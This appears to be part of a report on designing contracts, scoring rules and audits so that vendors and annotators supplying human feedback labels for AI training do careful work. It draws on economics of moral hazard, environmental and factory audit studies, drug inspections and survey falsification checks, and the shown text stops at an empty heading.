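Most peer prediction methods give honest annotators the highest score on average. But if a buyer pays a bonus only above a cutoff, an annotator may prefer a strategy that lowers their average score and raises their chance of a very high one. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) proposes "enforced agreement" for questions with two answers. The buyer fixes how often each answer should appear, for example half the time. If an annotator chooses the first answer on 60 items out of 100, the buyer switches ten of those at random and then counts matches with a peer. Someone who always chooses the first answer therefore ends up with random labels. If the peer is honest, honesty is the best choice under any bonus scheme that pays more for higher scores. The method doesn't correct for AI copying.

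Researchers have also begun to apply peer prediction to AI models instead of annotators. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) score a model's answer by how much it helps another model predict a third model's answer. They also prove that honesty is still approximately the best strategy when participants have different worldviews, if the pool is large and representative. That is encouraging for annotators with minority tastes, but three to five annotators per comparison is not a large pool.

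Experiments with people have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite three experiments in which participants reported honestly and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers. Shnayder and colleagues note that one of the encouraging experiments used questions with many possible answers, which makes collusion harder. Comparison questions often have only two possible answers. None of these studies tested peer prediction in a commercial labeling contract, and the AI correction has been tested only on simulated cheaters.

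A simpler alternative with a longer record is to check a random sample of the work against trusted grades. Gao and colleagues had students in a large university class grade each other's work over three years, while teaching assistants graded some of it at random. Where an assistant had graded the work, the student's reward depended on agreeing with the assistant. Otherwise it was fixed. They proved that this method needs fewer trusted grades than adding the same kind of checks to any of the peer prediction methods they examined, although Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checking as too wasteful. Peer prediction needs more because its checks have to outweigh both the effort that colluders save and the extra score they earn by agreeing with each other, whereas with a fixed reward the checks only have to outweigh the saved effort.

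Their proof assumes that the shortcut carries no information about quality, as might be true of an essay's length. A good chatbot's answer carries a lot, so random expert checks, like any expert relabeling, can miss annotators who copy it. A buyer worried about both problems could pay annotators based on random expert checks and use the corrected peer scores only to decide whose work to investigate.

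## What should the contract pay for?

Scoring annotators improves their work only if pay or future assignments depend on the score. The underlying problem is moral hazard, the temptation to save effort when the payer can't see it. Annotators can skip the reading, and a vendor can staff a project with cheaper people than it promised.

### Paying for evidence of effort

Holmström (1979) showed in *Moral hazard and observability* that when a payer has only imperfect evidence of effort, adding a signal to the contract can make both sides better off if and only if it carries information about effort that the payer's other measurements lack. Even a very noisy signal can meet this condition. This result is known as the informativeness principle, and according to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, economists regard it as the most robust result in research on moral hazard.

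Holmström gives the example of a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. Some breakdowns come from a component he can't influence. If the payer can find out which component failed, the repairman should earn more when it was the one outside his influence. For the same reason, a buyer should account for how hard the week's prompts were. This helps the buyer tell a careless annotator from one who had many close calls to judge, even though the prompts' difficulty isn't itself evidence of anyone's effort.

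The principle assumes that signals are free, but expert relabeling is expensive. The 1979 paper describes two ways to save money, investigating only when results look poor and checking at random. Checks can be extremely rare if they reveal effort exactly and the payer can impose very high penalties.

### Why pay per task discourages care

Suppose a vendor pays $5 per comparison. An annotator who spends ten minutes on each earns $30 an hour, while one who skims for three minutes earns $100 an hour. The vendor can count comparisons accurately but can't measure care well, so nearly all of the financial incentive is to hurry.

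*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs like this, in which several activities compete for a worker's time. Paying more for one activity draws attention away from the others. A payer can therefore encourage care either by rewarding it or by reducing the reward for speed. If care is essential and the payer can't measure it at all, the best contract in the paper's model is a fixed wage with no bonus for speed, even if speed is valuable and easy to measure.

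They use this to explain why contracts for remodeling a home rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and miserable. Commercial construction contracts often do, because commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality better. Similarly, factories that pay by the piece tend to monitor quality closely.

The argument for fixed pay depends on people being willing to do a certain amount of work and to divide their time as the payer asks. This may be true of a chemist who enjoys the questions, but it is less true of the OpenAI contractor who found no joy in the job and turned to a chatbot. Hourly pay also gives annotators a reason to work slowly, and someone can copy an AI's choice in seconds and bill for longer.

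Remote work makes the problem harder. Holmström and Milgrom predict that people who work at home should have more of their pay tied to performance, because an employer can't easily restrict what else they do there. Many annotators work remotely, so vendors have a good reason to pay them per task, even though doing so is especially likely to harm quality in this job. Dividing the work could partly solve this. Holmström and Milgrom find that a payer should give easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks to another. For example, a vendor could pay some annotators per task to find planted errors in code and others by the hour to judge tone.

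The evidence that piece rates damage quality is mixed. Al-Ubaydli, Andersen, Gneezy and List argue that a piece rate can signal that the payer is good at monitoring in general, which encourages workers to take care even over things the payer can't easily measure (Organizations and Markets' *A New Approach to Multitask Agency Problems*, 2012). This might work on new annotators, but the effect would probably wear off once they noticed that nobody objected to careless work.

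### How large must the penalty be?

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from the alternatives. For a vendor that cares only about money, cheating doesn't pay if

chance of detection × loss if detected ≥ cost saved

Suppose a vendor sells a batch of 10,000 comparisons for $100,000. A careful label costs the vendor $9, and a label copied from a chatbot costs $1. Copying 2,500 of the labels saves the vendor $20,000.

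| Chance of detection | Loss needed to deter | Is refusing to pay $100,000 enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $400,000 | No |
| 10% | $200,000 | No |
| 20% | $100,000 | Just enough |
| 50% | $40,000 | Yes |

An honest vendor makes $10,000 on this lot. If the chance of detection is 10% and the only penalty is refusal of payment, a dishonest vendor makes $30,000 nine times in ten and loses $70,000 one time in ten, averaging $20,000. At a 20% chance of detection, the average falls to $10,000, the same as for honest work.

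These figures assume that honest lots always pass. If the buyer wrongly rejects 5% of honest lots and catches 20% of dishonest ones, cheating adds only 15 percentage points to the chance of rejection, and the loss from a rejection has to be about $133,000. An honest vendor would then lose an average of about $6,700 per lot to wrongful rejections, and would add this to its price.

If the vendor is to lose more than the price of the lot, the penalty has to include something else, such as damages, money withheld from other lots or the loss of future orders. The buyer may be unable to collect a very large penalty, because a small vendor could go bankrupt first or a court could refuse to enforce a sum out of all proportion to the buyer's interest.

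Large penalties are even less suitable for individual annotators. An annotator who skims and guesses saves seven minutes per comparison, worth $3.50 at $30 an hour. Suppose one item in 20 is a gold question, which a guesser gets wrong half the time and a careful annotator 3% of the time. Guessing on an item raises the chance of a detected error by 2.35 percentage points, so the penalty for each detected error has to be about $149 to cancel the gain from guessing. A careful annotator who judges 240 comparisons in a week earns $1,200 and sees 12 gold questions. They have a 31% chance of getting at least one wrong and losing $149 or more. Few people would accept such a contract, so it makes more sense to base pay on a score from many checks.

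### Working down to the pass mark

A common way to use a score is to pay a bonus to everyone who reaches a pass mark. Liu and colleagues find that annotators who know the pass mark reduce their effort until they are only slightly above it, and a companion paper by Liu, Cai and colleagues extends this result to a wider range of tests.

Annotators who are far above the pass mark can save time by being a little less careful while barely lowering their chance of a bonus. Near the pass mark, the same reduction in care lowers that chance much more. So annotators become less careful until the time they would save by going further is worth no more than the bonus they would expect to lose.

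In the earlier example, fully careful annotators averaged 95% on the repeat questions. Suppose the buyer pays a $1,000 bonus for a score of at least 86%, the average for someone who judges 80% of items carefully and guesses on the rest. Judging the whole batch carefully takes $800 worth of the annotator's time, so guessing on 1% of items saves $8.

| Items judged carefully | Chance of a bonus with 100 repeats | Chance of a bonus with 400 repeats |
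|---|---|---|
| 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 93% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 88% | 90% | 99% |
| 80% | 57% | 54% |

With 100 repeats, the annotator does best by judging about 93% of the items carefully. With 400, that share falls to about 88%, because the score is more predictable and the annotator needs less of a safety margin. The extra checks therefore make the work worse, and to benefit from them the buyer also has to raise the pass mark or change the bonus.

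A vendor can do the same with a sampling plan. Suppose the buyer checks 200 labels and rejects the lot if six or more look defective, but its expert recognizes only one copied label in ten. If there are no other defects and the vendor copies 1,000 labels, it saves $8,000, and the buyer rejects the lot 1.6% of the time, which costs the vendor $1,600 on average. Copying 2,000 saves $16,000, but the buyer then rejects the lot 21% of the time, at an average cost of about $21,000, so a vendor that knows the plan will copy about 1,000.

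### Pay that rises with the score

The alternative is linear pay, which rises by the same amount for each additional point. In the example, judging another 1% of items carefully raises the expected score by 0.45 points. If the buyer pays $18 for each point above 50, the average score for guessing, the annotator earns an extra $8.10 on average, slightly more than the $8 of time it takes. The incentive is the same at every score, so the annotator always gains by judging more items carefully.

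*Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) gives another reason to prefer linear pay. A salesperson who has already met a monthly target, or can't meet it, may delay sales until the next month. Likewise, an annotator who has already failed too many checks to earn the bonus has no reason to read carefully for the rest of the batch.

Linear pay also exposes careful annotators to less risk. Under the $1,000 bonus with 100 repeats, the pass mark must be at least 91% for full care to be the annotator's best choice. At that mark, about 2.8% of fully careful annotators would fail by chance and lose the whole bonus. The standard deviation of their pay would be about $166, compared with $39 under the linear contract. Most people dislike risk, so the buyer has to pay them more to accept the bonus contract.

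Liu and colleagues calculate how quickly each contract approaches the ideal, which is what the buyer would gain if it could observe care directly. With n checks, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a bonus and 1/n under linear pay. They also prove that no other form of contract improves on the 1/n rate.

| Checks per annotator | Shortfall left under a bonus | Shortfall left under linear pay |
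|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 400 | 44% | 25% |
| 1,600 | 20% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 7% | 1% |

Each column is relative to that contract's own shortfall at 100 checks, so the table doesn't show which contract is better at 100. The rates also describe what happens with many checks, and few buyers will check one annotator 1,600 times.

Under linear pay, the number of checks a buyer needs is inversely proportional to the information in each one, so a more informative test requires fewer checks. Suppose the ideal is care on 90% of items, and take the 70% expert agreement and 95% repeat rate from the earlier examples. By Liu and colleagues' formula, a buyer would then need about 13 times as many expert checks as repeats.

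Which of the two contracts is better depends on how people cheat. Frick, Iijima and Ishii found earlier that if workers can choose only from a few fixed levels of effort, a bonus approaches the ideal exponentially fast, while linear pay approaches it more slowly. Liu and colleagues argue that effort varies continuously. This seems right for attention, but an annotator with a chatbot open may well copy either everything or nothing, and a simple bonus could work well against that.

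Linear pay can also reward carelessness if the score is easy to manipulate. An annotator who always chooses the longer answer repeats 100% of their choices and earns $900 under the linear contract without judging quality, while a fully careful annotator averages $810. Liu and colleagues' model excludes this possibility because it assumes that careless annotators choose at random.

Holmström's lecture describes a similar problem at the bank Wells Fargo, where strong sales incentives led some managers to open accounts without customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. A buyer should therefore never pay for consistency alone. The informativeness principle implies that the contract should also pay for agreement with an expert, because that measure can expose such shortcuts.

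### The vendor as middleman

The annotator usually has no contract with the buyer. Under the customer terms of Appen (2022), another labeling vendor, the customer orders services through a statement of work, while contributors choose tasks in return for "posted rewards". If a buyer offers the vendor a bonus for careful labels but the vendor still pays annotators a flat $5 per task, the bonus gives annotators no more reason to be careful. A buyer should therefore ask how the vendor pays annotators, and could write the payment method into the contract.

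It makes sense for the vendor to bear more of the risk than its annotators, because pooled checks give a more reliable measure of the vendor than of any one annotator, and a large company can absorb an unlucky result more easily than a freelancer can. In Liu and colleagues' model, risk is the only reason a contract falls short of the ideal. If the payee doesn't mind risk and payments can be as large as necessary, a linear contract achieves the ideal with any number of checks.

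The buyer could make the vendor's pay linear by deducting a fixed amount for each defect it finds, instead of accepting or rejecting the whole lot. If the buyer checks 200 of 10,000 labels and its expert recognizes one copied label in ten, each copied label has a 0.2% chance of being caught. A deduction of $4,000 for each one caught would, on average, cancel the $8 the vendor saves by copying a label. The buyer can raise the base price to cover the deductions an honest vendor should expect.

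A vendor that checks its own work also has to decide whether to fix the defects it finds. Suppose it finds 300 bad labels in the lot and could redo them for $2,700. If the buyer's expert would recognize all 300, the lot has a 56% chance of rejection, so the vendor is better off fixing them. If they are copied labels and the expert would recognize only one in ten, the lot will almost certainly pass, and hiding them saves the vendor $2,700. Vendors therefore have the strongest incentive to fix the defects that buyers are most likely to find.

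Penalties can make this worse if they also apply to defects the vendor reports, because a vendor that must pay for every known defect has a reason not to look for any. In *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design*, Dye and Sridharan (2005) study a worker who must both produce something and report honestly when it is ready. They find that the informativeness principle alone no longer determines which signals belong in the contract, because the severity of the conflict between the two sides also matters. A practical compromise is to let the vendor replace, at its own expense, any defective data it reports before delivery, and to reserve the larger penalties for defects the buyer discovers later.

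A buyer can also employ annotators directly instead of going through a vendor. Holmström and Milgrom cite research which found that electronics companies were more likely to employ their own sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure. By the same reasoning, a buyer should consider hiring its own annotators for the judgments it finds hardest to check.

### Holdbacks and replacements

Some defects appear only after the buyer has trained on the data. Holmström says in his lecture that pay should depend on information that arrives late if it is valuable, as when a company makes executives wait before selling their shares. A labeling contract can do the same with a holdback, a part of the price that the buyer pays later if no problem has appeared.

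Suppose the buyer has a 10% chance of detecting the 2,500 copied labels before it pays and, if it misses them, a 15% chance of detecting them over the next three months. With a holdback of $20,000, cheating costs the vendor an average of $12,700, which is less than the $20,000 it saves by cheating. The holdback would have to be about $74,000 for the average cost to equal the savings. A vendor that pays two-thirds of its revenue to annotators would then have to borrow to pay them.

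Combining the holdbacks from several lots is more practical. If the buyer keeps 20% of the price of each of six lots, it holds $120,000 by the end. If the vendor loses all of this when the buyer detects cheating in any lot, copying 2,500 labels in one lot costs the vendor about $36,000 on average. However, a buyer who can keep $120,000 by finding cheating may be too quick to conclude that the vendor cheated. Both sides need to agree beforehand on the test and on someone independent to settle disputes.

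The effect of requiring a vendor to replace defective work depends on how much it must replace. Redoing the whole lot properly costs the vendor $90,000, which deters cheating if the chance of detection is at least 22%. Redoing only the 2,500 copied labels costs $22,500, so the chance of detection would have to be at least 89%. If the vendor only has to replace the few copied labels that the buyer found in its sample, the penalty is negligible.

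### What should a warranty cover?

A warranty is a promise about the work, with a remedy if the promise is false. Holmström's analysis of accident insurance helps explain what the remedy should be. If a driver's care affects the chance of an accident but not the amount of damage, and the insurer doesn't mind risk, the driver should pay a fixed amount per accident and the insurer should cover the rest.

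A labeling vendor can reduce the number of defective labels that reach the buyer by taking more care, but the damage those labels do depends largely on how the buyer trains its model. It is therefore more sensible for the vendor to pay a fixed amount for each proven defect than to be liable for the model's performance.

The warranty should cover verifiable facts, such as who judged each item, what qualifications they had and whether the vendor checked their identity. A promise of "high-quality" labels is much harder to enforce when careful people disagree about the right label.

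The buyer should also write these promises into the signed contract or order form. Scale AI's *Master Software and Services Agreement* (2022) included a clause superseding the parties' other agreements about the services. Under a clause like this, a buyer may be unable to rely on an earlier assurance that every annotator had a degree.

### Audit rights and splitting the work

Audit rights let the buyer inspect evidence that the labels don't contain, such as session records, identity checks and payments to annotators. Under the deterrence condition, if these rights raise the chance of detection from 10% to 20%, they halve the loss needed for deterrence from $200,000 to $100,000. The buyer should obtain them before work begins, while the vendor still wants the contract, and they should allow random inspections as well as those prompted by suspicion.

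Splitting the work between vendors can help the buyer work out why quality appears to have dropped. Suppose one vendor's agreement with the buyer's experts falls from 70% to 64%. The annotators may have become careless, or the prompts may have become harder. If a second vendor's agreement falls just as much on the same prompts, harder prompts are the likelier explanation. This check requires both vendors to label some of the same items. Sending 500 of every 10,000 comparisons to both would add about 5% to the cost.

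A second vendor also makes the buyer's threat to leave more believable. But each vendor then has less of the buyer's future business to lose, so it has less reason to protect its reputation.

Comparisons between workers can also encourage collusion, as Holmström notes. Competing vendors may have little reason to collude, but they may recruit from the same pool of freelancers. A freelancer with accounts at two vendors could then supply both the label and the second opinion on it.

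## When do supplier audits work in other industries?

The right to inspect a vendor's records does little for a buyer unless a competent auditor uses it and reports honestly. Clothing brands and government regulators have relied on auditors for decades, and researchers have tested some of the results. Audits can change how suppliers behave, but when the supplier chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor often reports what the supplier wants.

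### Products, processes and management systems

A buyer that relabels a sample from a lot is inspecting the product. A process audit examines how the supplier did the work, such as whether a vendor verified a chemist's degree before assigning them chemistry tasks. Certification of a management system is a less direct check on the labels than a process audit, because the certifier examines whether a company has procedures for setting targets and for finding and correcting mistakes, and whether it follows those procedures.

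The best-known certificate of this kind is for ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management. It means that an outside certifier, usually chosen and paid by the company, found that the company's system met the standard. The standard sets no maximum defect rate, so the certificate doesn't show that any particular product is good, and two certified vendors could deliver labels of very different quality.

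A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on how a company protects and handles data. It always covers security, and the company can add other subjects, including confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", which means that a system handles data completely and accurately. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over several months. Security should matter to buyers, since some Scale AI files could be opened by anyone with the link. But a SOC 2 report doesn't show whether raters answered carefully, because a system can accurately record and deliver a random click.

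Certified organizations may still be better on average. *Strengthening organizational performance through accreditation research* cites a European project that scored hospitals on 229 criteria of quality and safety. Hospitals with no certificate or accreditation averaged 51.2%, compared with 60.0% for ten hospitals with an ISO 9000 certificate and 66.9% for those with health care accreditation. This doesn't show that certificates improve hospitals, because well-run hospitals may find it easier to get certified.

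### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year. The plant chooses an audit firm and pays it to visit three times, measure the pollution and report to the regulator. The rules limit an audit team to 15 plants a year, bar a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off firms that file false reports. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, and doing one properly at a textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

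Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. They left 240 plants under the old system and changed the rules for another 233, choosing at random which plants got the new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors. In the first year everyone received $900 per audit, which was enough to cover the work and a small profit.
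- Engineering colleges carried out back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' measurements at the same places. They came without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% of them over it. Most of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. A reading just under the limit keeps the plant out of trouble and probably attracts less attention than a much lower one.

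| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the particle readings show that some auditors still misreported their results. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the reform didn't work simply by attracting more honest firms.

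Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, because the regulator mostly saved its severe penalties for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% when a plant exceeded ten times the limit.

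The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all four. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but it probably wasn't enough on its own. Duflo and colleagues estimate that travel and sampling cost an auditor about $520 more than doing nothing, while the gap between the best and worst pay was only $350. Auditors probably also feared losing their assignments or their license. With a 20% back-check rate, an auditor who invents the readings for ten plants has an 89% chance of at least one back-check.

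The test also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300.

India has since adopted part of the idea nationally. The Environment Audit Rules issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment of auditors, but leave auditors' fees to later guidelines. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system also needs pooled fees and repeat audits.

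### What makes a factory auditor find more?

Clothing and electronics brands send auditors to factories to check for problems such as blocked exits and unpaid wages. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analyzed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers, all by one large auditing firm. Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. The study compared different audits of the same supplier, so lasting differences between factories can't explain the results.

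| Feature of the audit | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| The team included someone who had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team's best-trained member had taken one more auditing course | 2% more |
| The team was all women, instead of all men | about 6% more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all men | 7% more |
| The audit was unannounced | about 3% more, but possibly by chance |

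Returning auditors may become friendly with the managers or keep looking where they found problems last time. More experienced teams recorded more violations, up to a point. Neither graduate degrees nor the brand's training on its own program made a detectable difference.

Nobody back-checked these audits, so a longer list of violations isn't necessarily more accurate. The effect of who pays is also surprisingly small compared with the 80% drop in false reports in Gujarat. One possible reason is that in Gujarat the plant also picked the auditor, often for a fee too low to cover the work. In the factory data, the brand nearly always decided who would pay, and the auditing firm did thousands of other audits and had a reputation to protect. A buyer should therefore care at least as much about who chooses the auditor as about who pays.

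### The Ali Enterprises fire

On September 11, 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed 260 people, according to ECCHR, a legal human rights organization in Berlin. Short and colleagues write that locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some of the workers. Three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate for SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions.

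The Italian company RINA issued the certificate, but a subcontractor in Karachi had done the audit. A customer of the factory said it had also hired an independent auditor, who came four times "until no fire safety findings were left", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*. The last of those audits was in December 2011. The agency responsible for overseeing SA8000 certifiers began to investigate after the fire, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Q & A*.

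RINA (2018) replied to its critics that the factory met the standard at the time of the audit, two months before the fire, and that later evidence suggested it no longer did. Either the certificate was out of date almost as soon as RINA issued it, or the auditors overlooked or ignored conditions that could kill people, and the customer couldn't have told which from the certificate. Survivors' groups and their allies filed a complaint, but RINA refused to sign a mediated agreement to pay the families and improve its audits, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*.

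### Does surprise help?

A supplier that knows the date of an inspection can clean up beforehand. In Finland, inspectors gave the top grade to 50.6% of food producers on announced visits but only 37.8% on unannounced ones, according to *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments*. On unannounced visits, poor grades were 9.2 times as common for storage hygiene and 7.8 times as common for work clothes. Staff can fix both problems in a morning. However, this wasn't a controlled experiment, so the gap may partly reflect inspectors choosing to surprise the producers they trusted least.

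Ehlers, Simonsen and Jensen (2017) randomly assigned Danish hospitals to announced or unannounced inspections and found no difference in how well they met the performance indicators (*Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*). This is better evidence than the Finnish comparison, but it may not apply where staff can hide problems quickly. Australia made short-notice inspections of hospitals mandatory anyway, after its own trial, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*.

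Drug manufacturing should provide a more useful test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally warned foreign plants before inspecting them, and its inspectors might depend on the plant's own translators, according to *Drug Safety* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO. In March 2022 the FDA began comparing inspections in India and China at 72 hours' notice or less with inspections announced at least eight weeks ahead. By May 2024 it had started 110 short-notice inspections (94 in India and 16 in China) and 32 announced ones (20 in India and 12 in China), according to a later GAO report. It plans about 250 of each kind.

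The FDA was still evaluating interim results from the trial in January 2025, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged*. In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced foreign inspections. GAO's account of the trial doesn't compare the findings of announced and unannounced inspections, so we can't yet tell from it whether surprise works. It does show some drawbacks of unannounced visits. The FDA sends two inspectors for safety, instead of the one it usually sent before, and one team arrived to find that the plant had gone out of business.

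Surprise inspections also don't help if the inspector doesn't notice problems. According to New India Abroad's *E&C Republicans seek more information from FDA on its foreign drug inspection*, a congressional committee found that two FDA inspectors had reported no compliance issues in a combined 24 inspections in India. A third found none in 20 of 23 inspections in China, but found some in almost half of their inspections in the United States. *FDA Form 483s From India* (Brennan, 2015) reviewed 50 FDA reports on Indian plants and found problems that included staff altering official documents in front of an inspector, though the plants where the three inspectors found no issues may have been unusually good.

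### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

A labeling vendor that hires its own auditor has the same arrangement as Gujarat's old system. The buyer should choose the auditor and pay a fee that covers the work and doesn't depend on the result. But a buyer that can withhold payment for cheating also has a conflict of interest. Back-checks would protect the vendor from an auditor who exaggerates and the buyer from one who is lenient.

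Large developers could go further and pay into a common fund that assigns auditors to vendors at random. If an audit costs $200,000 and each of the seven large vendors gets two a year, the total would be $2.8 million, about 0.04% of those vendors' combined revenue. Split among the eight main customers, that is $350,000 each. The developers would have to share the auditors' findings about vendors, but not their own prompts or training methods. Drug regulators already do something similar. The FDA can accept European regulators' inspection reports in place of its own, so both sides don't have to inspect the same plants.

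### Inspecting people who work at home

Unlike factory workers, a labeling vendor's annotators may work from home in dozens of countries, where an auditor can't reasonably visit them. Remote inspection is possible, though. During the pandemic, the FDA reviewed drug plants' records remotely and used livestreamed video and screen sharing. Some of the record reviews led to import alerts.

An auditor could ask randomly chosen annotators to appear on video within an hour or two, show identification and answer a question about their field. If 5% of accounts are used by someone other than the account holder, and those people always fail the test, calling 59 accounts gives a 95% chance of finding at least one such account. Somebody who doesn't answer may only be asleep, so the auditor would need to try again before accusing anyone. The question about their field matters because an account holder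 who stays close to the phone could pass the identity check on behalf of the person doing the work.

A data vendor could edit its records before an audit, just as a supplier might clean up its site before a visit. To prevent this, the vendor could give the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the file. The auditor would choose which entries to examine only after receiving the code. This proves that nobody altered the logs later, but not that they were true when the vendor created them.

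A second firm could back-check one in five of the auditor's findings, for example by asking the same university about the same degree. Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman in which the payer secretly changes something and watches whether the monitor reports it. A buyer could test a vendor in a similar way by signing up a few annotators with invented degrees and counting how many the vendor accepts. The contract would have to allow this, and the buyer would have to discard the test annotators' labels.

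Audits also have to cover the people who do the work. The SA8000 certificate depended on a subcontractor that the factory's customers hadn't chosen, and labeling has similar layers. A right to inspect Scale AI's offices would help little if it didn't extend to Outlier, where the freelancers work. Even then, an audit may not reveal who is doing the labeling, because someone who rents out an account has reason to hide this from the vendor.

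Gujarat's dirtiest plants reduced their pollution because an honest audit report could lead to their electricity being cut off. A buyer's threat to a vendor has to be as believable. Threatening to dismiss the vendor in week three of a six-week contract often isn't believable, because the buyer needs the data. A price reduction that grows with the number of failed checks is easier to carry out. It also gives the vendor a reason to fix moderate problems, which Gujarat's regulator mostly didn't penalize.

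### What could an auditor examine?

An auditor can check a good deal without seeing the buyer's prompts. Buyers may be reluctant to show these to an outsider, particularly when they come from real users' conversations.

| Records | What they could reveal | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and qualification checks | Unverified degrees, one document used for several accounts | A qualified person who passes the work to someone else |
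| Work logs | Labels made too quickly, one device running many accounts | Someone who waits a few minutes and copies a chatbot |
| Payment records | Many accounts paid into one bank account, pay that rewards haste | Private deals to split the money |
| Rejected work and dismissals | How much bad work arrives and how much the vendor catches | Bad work that neither the vendor nor the auditor recognizes |

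Buyers can check work logs with simple arithmetic. Reading two 400-word answers at 250 words a minute takes a little over three minutes. An annotator who regularly chooses between such answers in 20 seconds isn't reading them in full, even if the labels look reasonable.

Records of rejected work could settle disputes like the one over spam in Google's project. Suppose annotators submit 10,000 labels and the vendor correctly rejects 2,000 of them as spam. An expert then examines 500 of the 8,000 accepted labels and finds 50 that are spam. The buyer can estimate that about 800 of the accepted labels are spam, and that the vendor catches roughly 71% of all spam (2,000 out of 2,800). If the material is secret, the buyer's own staff can examine the sample.

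An independent auditor could also help protect annotators' privacy. The auditor would see the identity documents and session recordings, while the buyer would learn only that, say, 3 of 200 accounts had failed. European data protection law would still apply to both the vendor and the auditor.

### Is there a standard for feedback data?

The closest existing standard for human feedback data is ISO/IEC 5259, an international series on data quality for analytics and machine learning. Its first four parts, published in 2024, cover terms, ways to measure data quality, requirements for managing it, and a process framework that includes guidance on labeling. A fifth part, on governance, followed in 2025.

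The series would give a buyer and vendor a shared vocabulary and a checklist for a process audit. As with ISO 9001, a vendor could meet the requirements for managing data quality and still have a high defect rate, so the contract would still have to define what counts as a defective label and limit how many the buyer will accept.

There is no well-known case of a developer or vendor publishing an independent audit of purchased feedback data, against this standard or any other, though some may have commissioned one privately.

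## How do survey research and clinical trials catch invented data?

Pollsters and drug companies also pay for work they don't see. A pollster pays a firm to interview people at home, and a drug company pays hospitals to examine patients and record the results. Both industries have looked for invented data for decades, and researchers have measured what some of the checks find.

### Interviewers who invent answers

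An interviewer who invents an interview at home saves a trip and still gets paid. Simmons, Mercer and colleagues (2016) report in *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys* that in 1945 the researcher Crespi blamed low morale more than dishonesty, pointing to long questionnaires, poor pay and bad weather. Inexperienced interviewers cheat more often and on a larger scale. In the few large surveys that researchers have examined, invented interviews rarely exceeded 5% of the total.

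The standard check is a re-interview, in which a second person contacts some of each interviewer's respondents, asks whether the interview took place and repeats a few questions. If an interviewer invented 10 of 50 interviews, checking five at random gives a 69% chance of finding at least one invented interview. If half were invented, the chance is over 97%.

The US Census Bureau re-interviews some households in its surveys, which can reveal invented responses. *Interviewer Falsification in Census Bureau Surveys* (Schreiner, Pennie and Newbrough, 1988) reports a falsification rate of 0.4% in the monthly survey behind the unemployment figures, but 6.5% in a survey of New York City housing. Since rates can vary this much within one organization, a labeling vendor's record on one project is a poor guide to the next.

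Interviewers now often work on tablets, which can record the interview's location, the time spent on each part and short stretches of audio. Simmons and colleagues consider these records promising but give no figures for how much cheating they reveal.

Re-interviews work because the respondent can be asked about the original interview, whereas only the annotator witnesses a comparison. The buyer can call the annotator to confirm who they are and whether they worked on the project. But asking why they chose an answer proves little, because most people in Wu's experiment readily explained choices they hadn't made.

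### The near-duplicate test

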